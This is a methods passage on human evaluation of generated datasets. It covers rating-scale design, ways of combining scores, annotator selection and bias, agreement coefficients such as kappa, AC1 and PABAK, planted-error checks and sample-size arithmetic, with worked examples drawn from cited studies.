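An anchor can fail because annotators misread it. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, Davide and Collovà (2026) tried to make a small language model correct its false answers by blocking its internal representation of the falsehood. Annotators then sorted the new answers into five categories. One category, "no regression", meant that the original answer was already right. Some annotators thought it meant that the answer hadn't got worse, so Davide and Collovà renamed it "already correct".

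On a scale with an odd number of points, annotators can choose the middle because the text is average, because it is good in some ways and bad in others, or because they can't decide. An even number of points forces them to lean one way, even if they have no opinion. Describing the middle point precisely and offering a separate "cannot judge" option is better. Leaving out a middle level that the criterion needs is worse, as with the World Cup tweet that fitted neither factuality score.

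There is little evidence that the number of points matters much by itself. *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation* (2025) used a four-point scale with no midpoint. The average correlation between annotators for fluency was 0.72 in English but only 0.55 in Chinese. *CoPiT* (2026), a study of translations from Mongolian, used a five-point scale. Agreement on fluency, on a measure similar to kappa, was 0.64 for Russian and 0.26 for English. The study covers only 12 sentences, so these figures are rough. Still, agreement varied widely between languages on the same scale.

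Averages can mislead when the steps between levels are unequal. Suppose every text in one dataset scores 2 for fluency on a three-point scale, while half the texts in another score 1 and half score 3. Both datasets average 2. But if a 2 means one typo and a 1 means the text is almost unreadable, the first dataset is clearly better. Giving the levels the values 0, 0.8 and 1 would produce averages of 0.8 and 0.5. No set of values is correct for every purpose, so a team should publish the number of items at each level as well as the average.

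### Why coarser scales produce more agreement

Davide and Collovà's data shows what happens when a team merges levels. Two people, working independently, classified the same 25 answers. They chose the same one of five categories for 17 answers, or 68%. When the researchers only distinguished between corrected and not corrected, the two people agreed on 21 answers, or 84%. An earlier round had paired a person with a language model. The kappas were:

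| Annotators | Two categories | Five categories |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| A person and a language model | 0.76 | 0.42 |

The paper gives 0.54 for the two people everywhere except in one paragraph, which has 0.45, probably because somebody swapped the digits. The 0.68 is consistent with the other published numbers, since one person counted 13 corrections and the other 11, and those counts with 84% agreement give 0.68.

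Merging the categories removed four of the two people's eight disagreements from the count without making anyone's judgement more accurate. In those four cases, they had chosen different categories on the same side of the new boundary. In the extreme case, a scale with only one point would produce perfect agreement but give no information about the answers.

With two categories, the language model agreed with a person more than the two people agreed with each other. Yes-or-no answers alone would not have shown that, in fifty judgements, the model used only three of the five categories and never marked an answer as degraded or already correct.

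Merging was still reasonable for Davide and Collovà because their main question was whether the model had corrected itself. They base their conclusions on the two categories and report the five only as a description. A team can merge levels after scoring but can't recover distinctions that annotators never recorded.

Some distinctions are valuable even though people disagree about them. Ghosh and Chan (2024), in *LL-INSTRUCT*, had GPT-4 write about 70,000 instruction items for English language tests. Ten experts, working in pairs, checked 250 of them. Agreement, again on a measure similar to kappa, was:

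| What the experts judged | Options | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Is the instruction factual? | 2 | 0.93 |
| Is the output correct? | 2 | 0.78 |
| Does the input match the instruction? | 2 | 0.67 |
| Does the explanation justify the output? | 4 | 0.52 |
| Is the item valid for a language test? | 3 | 0.49 |

The two criteria with more than two options have the lowest agreement, but they may also be the hardest to judge. On validity, the experts mostly disagreed about whether an item was ready for use or needed some editing. For example, some thought a real test would provide a list of options instead of simply asking for the tense of a sentence. Merging "ready" with "needs editing" would hide this disagreement, but a test publisher needs to know how many items to edit.

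Yes-or-no criteria do not always have the highest agreement. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), a software framework for scoring with rubrics, includes a set of 100 chatbot conversations. A language model wrote the conversations and labeled them on six criteria, and a second round of annotation covered 50 of them. Kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.87 for naturalness, which was rated on a four-point scale, but 0.62 for factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion. The disagreements about accuracy were typically over whether an omission counts as a factual error.

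However, Rao and Callison-Burch warn against comparing these two figures. For naturalness, they use a version of kappa that penalises disagreements by the square of their distance, so a difference of one point counts only a ninth as much as a difference of three. If two annotators use all four points equally often, agree on 60% of the items and differ by one point on the rest, ordinary kappa is 0.47 but the weighted version is 0.84.

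Another weakness of yes-or-no criteria is that, when nearly every item passes, a grader can match most of the verdicts by approving everything, as with the near-perfect fluency scores. When Rao and Callison-Burch had a language model grade students' chemistry answers, it matched the human grader in 27 of 29 cases on each of two criteria, yet kappa was 0.47 for one and 0 for the other.

Splitting a scale into several yes-or-no questions can also cause problems. The chemistry rubric had separate criteria for a full and a partial explanation of the same point. On the partial one, the model matched the human grader only 16% of the time, because it tended to give credit where the grader had not. Perhaps it treated a full explanation as meeting the partial criterion too. A single three-point scale would have prevented it from giving credit for both.

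### When one impression affects every score

Putting all the criteria on one screen saves time because annotators read each text only once. But a clumsy sentence may then lower the factuality score, or an elegant one may raise it. This is called the halo effect, and separate scores are of little use if it makes them all reflect the same general impression.

*Mitigating Cognitive Biases in Multi-Criteria Crowd Assessment* (2024) reports that crowd workers' ratings varied less when they rated several criteria at once, which suggests a halo effect. An experiment by Hosking and colleagues also suggests one, because people reported more contradictions when shown the wrong request.

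A correlation between criteria is weaker evidence, because some texts really are bad in several ways at once. In *A Human Evaluation of AMR-to-English Generation Systems* (2020), the correlation between fluency and adequacy (whether a sentence conveys the intended meaning) fell from 0.68 in a pilot to 0.58 in the main survey. The survey had clearer instructions and fewer very bad sentences, and either change could explain the drop.

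Statistical corrections for true quality don't fully solve this problem. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) estimates the halo effect in essay scoring after adjusting for how good the essays were. For the same human raters, the estimates ranged from 0.00 to 0.26 when the adjustment used only human scores, but from 0.36 to 0.59 when it also used scores from language models. Halo estimates from two studies are therefore comparable only if both studies made the adjustment in the same way.

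A team can reduce the effect by having annotators score each criterion separately. In *Generating Text from Uniform Meaning Representation*, annotators judged fluency first, without seeing the reference text, and judged adequacy in a separate survey. This takes longer because annotators have to read the texts twice. To find out whether it is worth the extra time, a team could randomly assign half of its annotators to score everything on one screen and the other half to score one criterion at a time. If scores on the different criteria are more strongly correlated in the first group, the shared screen is probably the reason.

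### Four ways to combine the scores

Consider five invented items, scored on the four usual criteria:

| Item | Fluency (1–3) | Coherence (1–3) | Factuality (0–1) | Label accuracy (0–1) | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.67 |
| E | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |

The mean is 2.8 for fluency and coherence, and 0.8 for factuality and label accuracy. The mean uses every score, but it treats the steps between points on the scale as equal and doesn't show how the scores are distributed.

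The full-score rate is 80% for every criterion. This rate doesn't depend on the steps between scores being equal, but it treats a 2 and a 1 as equally bad. Some teams instead count all scores at or above a threshold. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) reports both the mean on a five-point scale and the share of answers that score at least 4. Two sets of answers can have the same mean but very different shares. If every answer scores 4, the mean is 4 and the share is 100%. If half score 3 and half score 5, the mean is still 4 but the share is 50%.

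The joint pass rate is the share of items that pass every criterion. If passing requires full marks, only item A passes, and the rate is 20%. If a 2 is enough for fluency and coherence, A, B and C pass, and the rate is 60%. The joint pass rate is usually the most relevant figure for a team that wants to know how many items it can use unchanged, but readers can interpret it only if the team states what counts as a pass.

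For a weighted sum, the team converts each score to a value from 0 to 1, multiplies it by the criterion's weight, adds the results and divides by the total weight. In the table, factuality and label accuracy have a weight of 2 and the other criteria have a weight of 1. This produces a single number for ranking items, but strong scores on other criteria can offset a serious fault.

A weighted sum can hide a serious fault behind high scores on other criteria. *Autorubric* weights its chatbot rubric 10 for satisfaction, 8 for helpfulness, 5 for naturalness, 4 for length, 10 for factual accuracy and 6 for specificity. A response that fails on accuracy but gets full marks on everything else scores 33/43, or 0.77. An accurate response of the right length that is one step below the top on the other four criteria scores 0.78. These scores are nearly equal, although the inaccurate response could teach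 a model something false. A team selecting training data should first remove items with disqualifying faults, and use a weighted sum only to rank the rest.

Separate rates for each criterion don't determine the joint pass rate. Suppose that 100 items have pass rates of 98%, 96% and 94% on three criteria. That means 2, 4 and 6 failures. If they all fall on different items, 12 items have a fault and the joint rate is 88%. If they overlap as much as possible, the same 6 items account for all of them, and the joint rate is 94%. In general, with pass rates p₁ to pₖ:

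1 − [(1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₖ)] ≤ joint pass rate ≤ the lowest of the pₖ

The lower limit is zero if the formula gives a negative number. Adding criteria widens the range. With ten criteria at 98% each, the joint rate could be anywhere from 80% to 98%.

### The Self-Instruct quality review

Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022), in *SELF-INSTRUCT*, published both the separate rates and the joint one. They had GPT-3 write about 52,000 instructions with 82,000 inputs and outputs, then trained GPT-3 on the result. To check the data, they drew 200 instructions at random and took one random example of each. One of the researchers answered three yes-or-no questions about every item:

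| What the researcher checked | Items that passed |
|---|---|
| The instruction makes sense as a task | 92% |
| The input suits the instruction | 79% |
| The output answers the request correctly | 58% |
| All three | 54% |

The three separate rates average 76%, which would have made the data look much better than it was, because nearly half of the items had at least one fault.

Given the separate rates, the joint rate could have been anywhere from 29% to 58%, and it would have been about 42% if the faults had been independent. The actual 54% is close to the maximum, so the faults overlapped heavily. Of the 116 items with an acceptable output, 108 also had a valid instruction and an appropriate input. The wording of the third question probably contributed to this overlap. It asks whether the output is a correct response to the instruction and input, and it is hard to respond correctly to an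 invalid task.

Wang and colleagues add that most of the faulty items were still in the right format or partly correct, so they could be useful for training. Their yes-or-no questions can't show how many items this applies to, but a middle option for rating the output would have.

GPT-3 is long out of date, so the percentages can't be used to judge current generators. They also depend on the judgement of one person, who had helped create the method.

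### What to report with a score

Readers can make these criticisms because Wang and colleagues published the questions, the sample size and the annotator's role. However, Belz and Thomson (2025) write in *HEDS 3.0*, the published version of their form, that researchers commonly mention only the number of evaluators and the criteria before presenting tables of average ratings.

Researchers use Belz and Thomson's form to record how many items people scored, how the items were selected, who the evaluators were, what training they had and what they saw on screen. For each criterion, researchers also record its name, definition and possible scores, the exact question, the method of combining the scores and the evaluator agreement. Belz and Thomson recommend completing the form before the evaluation starts, which makes it harder to choose a flattering way of combining the scores afterwards.

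In *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, Winata, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) present DataRubrics, a rubric for judging how well a paper documents its dataset. They object to the yes-or-no checklists that conferences use, because these can't describe mixed cases, such as labels from both people and language models. Their categories for quality checks are one expert, several experts, one non-expert, several non-experts, an AI model, another automatic process, and no check. If a paper doesn't describe its annotators, they count as non-experts. DataRubrics also covers whether the annotators' guidelines contained instructions, a rubric and examples.

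Readers often can't work out such details. Winata and colleagues had experts apply DataRubrics to 100 papers, and a second expert corrected each result. When the team rechecked the annotations with the help of a language model, 26% were still wrong. A common mistake was classifying human annotations as model-generated.

HEDS covers each criterion separately, so a team evaluating generated training data has to add the joint pass rate and what counted as a pass. The team should also state which filters the data had gone through before scoring. Wang and colleagues, for instance, had already removed near-duplicate instructions and outputs that repeated the input, so their 54% describes the filtered data.

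## Annotators and the agreement between them

Two teams can use the same rubric and scale and still get different scores, because different people apply them. Most teams choose from four groups:

| Annotators | Main strength | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|
| The dataset's authors | They know the rubric and the purpose of the data. | They want the data to be good, and may read into a text what they meant the prompt to produce. |
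| Hired experts | They notice errors that require specialist knowledge. | They may apply the standards of their field where ordinary readers would be satisfied. |
| Crowd workers | A team can hire many of them quickly. | They earn more per hour by working faster, and accepting an item is usually quickest. |
| Native speakers | They notice stilted phrasing. | They may mark down usage from other regions, and have no special ability to check facts. |

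Expertise can matter even when judging realism. *StagePilot* (An, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated online grooming conversations for use in prevention training. Six adult annotators gave the excerpts an average of 3.9 out of 5 for coherence and 4.1 for naturalness. Four professionals in online safety recognised real tactics in the excerpts, but thought the conversations moved too fast, with the adult asking for secrecy before building enough trust. The six annotators were not asked about pacing, and most people wouldn't know how such conversations usually develop.

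Crowd workers can cost more than they seem to, because a team also pays for the bad work it discards. For *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), annotators decided whether "they" referred to one person or several. Crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 examples, but the researchers discarded the work of 23 of the 41 workers, which raised the cost to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Local students cost $68.75. They were also more accurate than crowd workers who called themselves experts in English (80.8% against 68.5%), though the sample was too small to rule out chance.

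Strict entry requirements can reduce this waste. *SimulatorArena* (2025) admitted only workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks, a 98% approval rate and a special status on the platform, and marked about 6% of them as low quality. These workers held conversations with AI assistants instead of labelling text, so the two rejection rates aren't directly comparable.

### Hiding where an item came from

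Authors who score their own data should not know which items a model generated, because knowing can bias their scores. An author who hopes the method works may give a borderline item the benefit of the doubt, while someone who distrusts machine writing may object to a clumsy phrase that they would forgive in a person's writing.

To prevent this, a team can mix generated items with comparable human-written ones, format them the same way, and have someone who isn't scoring keep the list of sources. The human-written items also show what score ordinary text gets under the rubric. Authors who have read a lot of the generator's output may still recognise its style, so outside annotators are safer.

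### A calibration round

In a calibration round, annotators score a practice batch separately, then compare scores and agree on what each point on the scale means. Chebrolu, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *From Passive to Persuasive*, report agreement before and after such a round. They altered a language model's internal activity to make it more empathetic or a better negotiator, and three annotators rated its replies without knowing which version of the model had written them.

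The team measured agreement with the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between items. The rest comes from differences between annotators and from random error.

| Round | Items | Average ICC |
|---|---|---|
| Practice, on negotiations | 75 | 0.774 |
| Emotional conversations | 200 | 0.883 |
| Negotiations | 200 | 0.911 |

These figures describe the reliability of the three annotators' average score, which is higher than that of a single annotator's score. The standard conversion gives a single annotator an ICC of roughly 0.53 in practice, 0.72 on the emotional conversations and 0.77 on the negotiations.

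Chebrolu and colleagues credit the training for the rise from 0.774 to 0.883, and it probably helped. But the rise also reflects a change of material, from negotiations to emotional conversations. ICC is higher when the items differ more in quality, even if the annotators are no more careful. Two of the annotators also discussed how their practice scores compared with the third's, so they may have learned that person's mistakes along with the rubric.

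The practice round also helped find bad questions. The annotators disagreed systematically on questions about factual plausibility, so the team left these out of the final scores. The team kept a question about whether a reply contradicted itself, but its ICC was the lowest both in the practice round (0.633) and on the emotional conversations (0.735).

### Annotators who use language models

A team that pays for human judgement may get a language model's instead. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, a study done soon after ChatGPT appeared, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a crowdsourcing platform, summarise scientific abstracts, and used keystroke records and a text classifier to look for machine-written summaries. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) reports the study's estimate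 that 30% to 40% of workers used a language model.

Newer evidence is mixed. Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Zhang and others, in which 34% of participants on Prolific, another platform, said they used language models for open-ended questions. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) matched donated ChatGPT messages to Prolific tasks by time. It found that assisted submissions were rare and highly concentrated, but that the researchers who had commissioned the tasks routinely approved them. The true rate may be higher, because people who cheat may be less willing to donate their messages, and ChatGPT logs don't show the use of other models.

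Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected free-text answers from crowd workers. Of those 100, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The most common signs were an AI-like writing style and unusually fast completion. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to answer parts of the survey.

Most of this evidence concerns writing tasks. Rubric scores are harder to check for model use because they contain no text whose style can be examined. Workers have less reason to use a model when scoring takes little effort, but checking facts is slow enough to make one tempting. Completion times and written reasons for the scores can still reveal some cases. According to Velutharambath and colleagues, explicit instructions and technical barriers, such as disabling copy and paste, can reduce the use of language models but not eliminate it.

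For generated training data, undisclosed use is especially harmful, because the same model may have written the items and supplied the supposedly human scores.

### Formulas for agreement

James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews the main measures of agreement. Most have the same form as kappa, where Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ the agreement expected by chance:

coefficient = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

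The coefficients differ mainly in how they estimate chance. In this table, k is the number of categories and pⱼ is the share of all ratings in category j:

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Pₒ = matching items / all items | How often two annotators give the same score |
| Cohen's kappa | Pₑ = Σ aⱼbⱼ | Two annotators score at random, each keeping their own shares aⱼ and bⱼ of every category |
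| Fleiss' kappa | Pₑ = Σ pⱼ² | Any number of annotators score at random from the same pooled shares |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ | Observed disagreement Dₒ relative to chance disagreement Dₑ |
| Gwet's AC1 | Pₑ = Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ) / (k − 1) | Chance agreement is low when most ratings fall into one category |
| PABAK | Pₑ = 1/k | Random annotators use every category equally often |

For Fleiss' kappa, the observed agreement on an item is the share of annotator pairs that gave the same score. If two of three annotators accept an item and the third rejects it, one of the three pairs agrees, so its observed agreement is 1/3.

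Alpha is the most flexible of these measures. It can handle missing scores, and on a rating scale it can count a one-point difference as a smaller disagreement than a four-point difference. For two annotators with complete data, alpha is closer to Fleiss' kappa than to Cohen's kappa, and it approaches Fleiss' kappa as the sample grows. James incorrectly writes that it equals Cohen's kappa in this case.

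PABAK stands for prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa. With two categories, it is simply 2Pₒ − 1, so it contains no information beyond percent agreement.

A reported agreement coefficient may have been computed with the wrong formula. An and colleagues report an AC1 of −0.05 for two annotators who agreed on whether the text seemed human for 90% of excerpts. The correct value is about 0.89, and the formula for Fleiss' kappa gives −0.05. In another pair, one annotator judged every excerpt human-like and the other judged none of them human-like. This complete disagreement can't be seen in the published average of 81.6% human-like.

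### Why nearly uniform scores lower kappa

Suppose two annotators check 100 labels, and compare a sample in which almost every label passes with one in which about half do:

| | Nearly all pass | About half pass |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 95 | 48 |
| Only the first accepts | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second accepts | 3 | 3 |
| Both reject | 0 | 47 |
| Percent agreement | 95% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.02 | 0.90 |
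| Fleiss' kappa | −0.03 | 0.90 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.02 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| PABAK | 0.90 | 0.90 |

In the first sample, one annotator accepts 97 of the 100 labels and the other accepts 98. If they chose labels at random at these rates, they would both accept 0.97 × 0.98 of the labels and both reject 0.03 × 0.02, for a total expected agreement of 95.12%. Their actual agreement is slightly lower, at 95%, so Cohen's kappa is (0.95 − 0.9512) / (1 − 0.9512), or about −0.02.

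Chance agreement is only 2 × 0.975 × 0.025, or about 5%, under AC1 and 50% under PABAK, though the annotators' answers are the same in each calculation. In the second sample, all the formulas give a chance agreement of about 50%, so their results match.

Kappa is also unstable when scores are nearly uniform. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) explains that 1 − Pₑ is then so small that slight changes have a large effect. If the second annotator had rejected one of the three labels that only they accepted, Cohen's kappa would have risen from −0.02 to 0.31.

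If only one of two annotators accepts everything, Cohen's kappa is 0 however carefully the other works, because observed agreement equals chance agreement. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports such a case and also gives percent agreement and AC1. If both annotators accept everything, kappa is undefined because the formula becomes 0/0. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two raters who agreed in all 14 cases, but "undefined" would have been more accurate.

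### Generated dialogues about cyberbullying

*Do Social Patterns Hold in Synthetic Data?* (Kazemi, Qadeer and colleagues, 2026) shows how much measured agreement depends on the choice of coefficient. The study compared real chats, in which teenagers had played bullies, victims and their supporters, with cyberbullying conversations that GPT-4o, Grok-2 and Llama 3.3 generated from the same four scenarios and roles.

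The researchers cut three 20-message snippets from each of 9 authentic and 24 generated conversations, for a total of 99. A senior social scientist and two senior computer scientists scored the snippets independently, without knowing which were generated. They judged whether each snippet contained cyberbullying, then rated from 1 to 5 how well it fitted the scenario, how plausible the roles were, and how much it resembled a real exchange between teenagers.

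| Question | Fleiss' kappa | PABAK-OS | Authentic | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberbullying present | 0.509 | 0.704 | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Scenario relevance | 0.012 | 0.917 | 4.73 | 4.57 | 4.94 | 4.74 |
| Role plausibility | 0.073 | 0.787 | 4.51 | 3.94 | 4.71 | 4.40 |
| Social realism | −0.030 | 0.861 | 4.38 | 4.11 | 4.04 | 4.36 |

PABAK-OS is a version of PABAK for ordinal scales. Kazemi and colleagues argue that it is the better measure here because most ratings were 4s and 5s, and kappa can then be close to zero even when annotators give similar scores. They conclude from the PABAK-OS values that the annotators agreed strongly and that the human evaluation is valid.

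Some evidence supports moving away from kappa in such cases. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. But it also cites a warning by Vach and Gerke that AC1 isn't a corrected version of kappa, because it uses a different model of chance and therefore estimates something else.

The argument against relying on PABAK-OS is that a low kappa correctly indicates that evidence is missing. When nearly every item gets a high score, the sample can't show whether annotators can tell good items from bad ones. Two people who accepted labels at random without reading them, at rates of 97% and 98%, would on average agree about as often as the annotators in the first sample above. Their AC1 would be about 0.95 and their PABAK about 0.90. Two excellent annotators who disagreed about five borderline labels could produce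 the same figures.

The ratings of scenario relevance, which average about 4.75 overall, have this weakness. Annotators who gave 5s to a random 74.5% of snippets and 4s to the rest would produce the same average, and two of them rating the same snippet would differ by one point 38% of the time. Kazemi and colleagues don't give their agreement formula, but a common one penalises the squared difference between ratings. Ratings spread evenly over five points have an average squared difference of 4, so the random annotators would score 1 − 0.38/4, or about 0.905, compared with the published value of 0.917.

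The annotators probably did not score at random. On role plausibility, they gave Grok-2 an average of 4.71 and GPT-4o 3.94, a gap that is unlikely to be chance. Fleiss' kappa counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, so it can miss such patterns. The annotators also agreed moderately about whether bullying was present, the one question on which many snippets failed. PABAK-OS is evidence that their ratings were close together, but not that they could reliably distinguish a realistic snippet from an unrealistic one.

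The 66.7% for GPT-4o presumably refers to 16 of 24 snippets, because two thirds of eight conversations isn't a whole number. Kazemi and colleagues conclude from it that about a third of GPT-4o's conversations contain no identifiable cyberbullying. But those conversations averaged about 119 messages, and three snippets cover only half of that, so the bullying may have occurred elsewhere in them.

Annotators rated most of the generated dialogues as realistic, but the statistics of the whole collection were distorted:

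| Measure | Authentic | GPT-4o | Grok-2 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victims' supporters: messages that defend or apologise | 25% | 71% | 99% | 81% |
| Victims' supporters: humorous messages | 5.4% | 0.1% | 0% | 0.1% |
| Bullies: swear words per 100 words | 8.7 | far fewer | 37.6 | 8.9 |

The bullies in Grok-2's chats swore about four times as much as the real ones, yet the model scored highest on role plausibility, above the authentic chats. Llama 3.3 almost matched the authentic chats on social realism, although its victims' supporters were on the defensive more than three times as often. Each defensive message may be believable, and someone who reads 20 messages can't know that defensiveness dominates the whole collection. A team that needs realistic frequencies has to compare them with real data.

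The size of these distortions is uncertain. There were only ten authentic conversations, all from role-play. A GPT model identified the defensive and humorous messages, so some differences may be classification errors. The swearing figures are more dependable because they come from a word list.

### Shared mistakes and planted errors

Even high agreement on a varied sample doesn't make the scores correct. If every annotator believes that bats are blind, they will all mark that claim as accurate in a generated text. Annotators are more likely to share mistakes if they have similar backgrounds, learned the rubric from the same person or consulted the same language model.

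Planted errors directly test whether annotators' judgments are correct. They help correct label accuracy estimates and reveal missed factual errors. They also show what share of planted errors each annotator catches and what share of sound items each wrongly rejects.

Planted errors also solve the problem of nearly uniform scores. Suppose a team adds 20 wrong labels to the first sample in the table, which has 100 labels. Both annotators catch 16 of the wrong labels, the first annotator alone catches 2, the second alone catches 1, and both miss the last. Cohen's kappa for all 120 labels rises from −0.02 to 0.76. The first annotator caught 90% of the planted errors and the second 85%. These rates are better to report than the new kappa, which depends on how many errors the team chose to plant.

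Ordinary screening questions are a weaker test. Schroeder and colleagues chose theirs from quotations on which earlier annotators strongly agreed. Such questions can identify workers who misunderstood the task, but they are too easy to show whether a worker would notice a subtle error.

Chang, Mao and Qi (2026), in *PADMÉ*, ran something close to a planted-error test. They instructed language models to act as customer-service agents with different levels of qualities such as friendliness or clarity. Six colleagues, in two panels of three, then chose the better conversation in each of 150 pairs without seeing the instructions. The majority chose the intended one in 73.3% of pairs. Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.35, and kappa between individual annotators ranged from 0.12 to 0.63. Even when two annotators both said they were certain, they disagreed on 15% to 32% of pairs, depending on which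 two were compared.

Not all the mismatches were the annotators' mistakes, because a model told to do worse may still do well. Chang and colleagues used two language models to filter out doubtful pairs. The majority chose the intended conversation in 84.6% of the pairs that passed, but in only 14 of the 36 that the first model rejected. Editing a checked item gives a more reliable answer key. For example, if someone changes a correct date in a text, the new date is certainly wrong.

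## What a small sample shows about a large dataset

Annotators can vouch only for the items they read, even if they catch every planted error. To draw conclusions about the rest of the dataset, a team needs a random sample and an estimate of the sampling error.

In a simple random sample, every item is equally likely to be chosen. A program can number the items and draw 50 at random without repeats. The first 50 items in the file are not a random sample. They may all come from the same few prompts, because files often keep a generator's output in prompt order.

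### From 50 items to 4,678

Zhao and colleagues report a label score of 0.94 for the Emotion dataset. Suppose for simplicity that this means 47 of 50 labels were correct. At the same 6% error rate, about 280 of the dataset's 4,678 labels would be wrong. But another sample of 50 items could easily have contained one wrong label, or five.

A 95% confidence interval shows how much this matters. If a team drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For small samples, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one. With n items, an observed share p and z = 1.96, the Wilson interval is:

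(np + z²/2) / (n + z²) ± z√(np(1 − p) + z²/4) / (n + z²)

For 47 correct labels out of 50:

1. The centre is (47 + 1.92) / (50 + 3.84), or 0.909.
2. The distance to either end is 1.96 × √(2.82 + 0.96) / 53.84, or 0.071.
3. The interval therefore runs from about 84% to 98%.

Between 2.1% and 16.2% of the 4,678 labels could be wrong, or roughly 100 to 760. The interval for accuracy is centred below 94% because the formula in effect adds two correct and two wrong items to the sample.

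The usual textbook formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 87.4% to 100.6%, which goes above the maximum possible 100%. Its intervals also tend to be too narrow. In simulations with 100 items, Bowyer and colleagues found that its 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, found that this rate fell below 90% for samples under 50 when accuracy was high, and was sometimes 60% or less.

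With the same 94%, larger samples would give these Wilson intervals:

| Items read | Label accuracy | Wrong labels among 4,678 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 84% to 98% | 100 to 760 |
| 100 | 88% to 97% | 130 to 580 |
| 200 | 90% to 97% | 160 to 480 |
| 400 | 91% to 96% | 190 to 410 |

Halving the width of the confidence interval takes about four times as many items. The size of the dataset makes little difference unless the sample is a large part of it. To estimate a rate near 50% to within five percentage points, a team needs about 384 items from a dataset of a million and 355 from one of 4,678. When the sample exceeds a tenth of the dataset, *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (Klie, Haladjian and colleagues, 2024) recommends using exact formulas for sampling without replacement.

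*LLM_annotate* (Rosenbusch, 2026) presents a program that uses language models to label the behaviour of fictional characters. By default, a person then reviews 100 random labels, and the program calculates intervals for the results automatically. For *The Simpsons Movie*, Rosenbusch judged 95% of the labels correct (interval 89% to 98%), 4% questionable (2% to 10%) and 1% incorrect (0% to 5%). These are Bayesian intervals, but the Wilson formula gives the same figures after rounding. The review doesn't cover relevant actions that the model missed.

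None of these intervals allows for annotators' mistakes. Suppose the people who accepted 47 of the 50 labels accept 95% of correct labels and 40% of wrong ones, as in the earlier example. Correcting both ends of the interval for annotator error then widens it from 84–98% to 80–100%.

### Why 250 ratings are not 250 items

When five annotators score the same 50 items, they produce 250 ratings, but the sample size is still 50. A second opinion on a label helps to settle whether that label is right, but adds no information about the thousands of labels that nobody read. Putting n = 250 into the formula would therefore wrongly narrow the interval to between 90% and 96%.

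Anglin uses a correction called the design effect for texts that share an author, and it works equally well for ratings that share an item:

design effect = 1 + ρ(B − 1)

Here B is the number of ratings per item, and ρ is the correlation between ratings of the same item. The effective sample size is the number of ratings divided by the design effect. If the five annotators always agree, ρ is 1 and the 250 ratings have an effective sample size of 50. If ρ is 0.5, it is about 83, and the interval runs from 87% to 97%. It is 250 only if ρ is 0, which means that the annotators agree no more often than chance.

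A fixed budget is therefore usually better spent on new items than on repeat ratings. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) compares studies with one rating per document to studies with two ratings for half as many documents, and the single ratings gave consistently more stable results. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) supports using more raters for subjective judgements. For a dataset on toxic language, the best number of raters rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items. Extra raters are more worth paying for when readers' opinions differ, as they do about toxicity, than when a label has one right answer.

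### When annotators find no errors

A clean sample doesn't prove the dataset is clean. If a share p of all items is faulty, the chance of drawing n items without a fault is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n. With no errors in 50 items, the true error rate could still be almost 6%, or about 270 wrong labels in the Emotion dataset. The textbook interval would shrink to a single point at zero, and *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) points out that this implies certainty just because nobody observed an error.

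The same equation gives the sample size needed to find a rare fault. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one example of a fault that affects 1% of the data, a team has to read n items, where:

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.99) ≈ 299

If a fault affects 1% of items, a team needs to check 299 randomly chosen items to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Checking 50 would give only about a 40% chance. For a fault in one item per thousand, the team would need to check about 3,000. These figures hold only if annotators recognise the fault whenever they see it. If they miss it 40% of the time, the team would need about 500 items instead of 299 for the 1% fault.

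### Choosing which items to read

Error rates can differ widely within a dataset. In *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, Larson and Leach (2026) reviewed the labels of 400,000 scanned documents from lawsuits against tobacco companies. About 10.5% of the labels were wrong overall, but the rate was 1.5% for résumés and 31.3% for letters. The 16 categories are equally large, so a random sample of 50 would contain about three letters, far too few to show how often letters are mislabeled.

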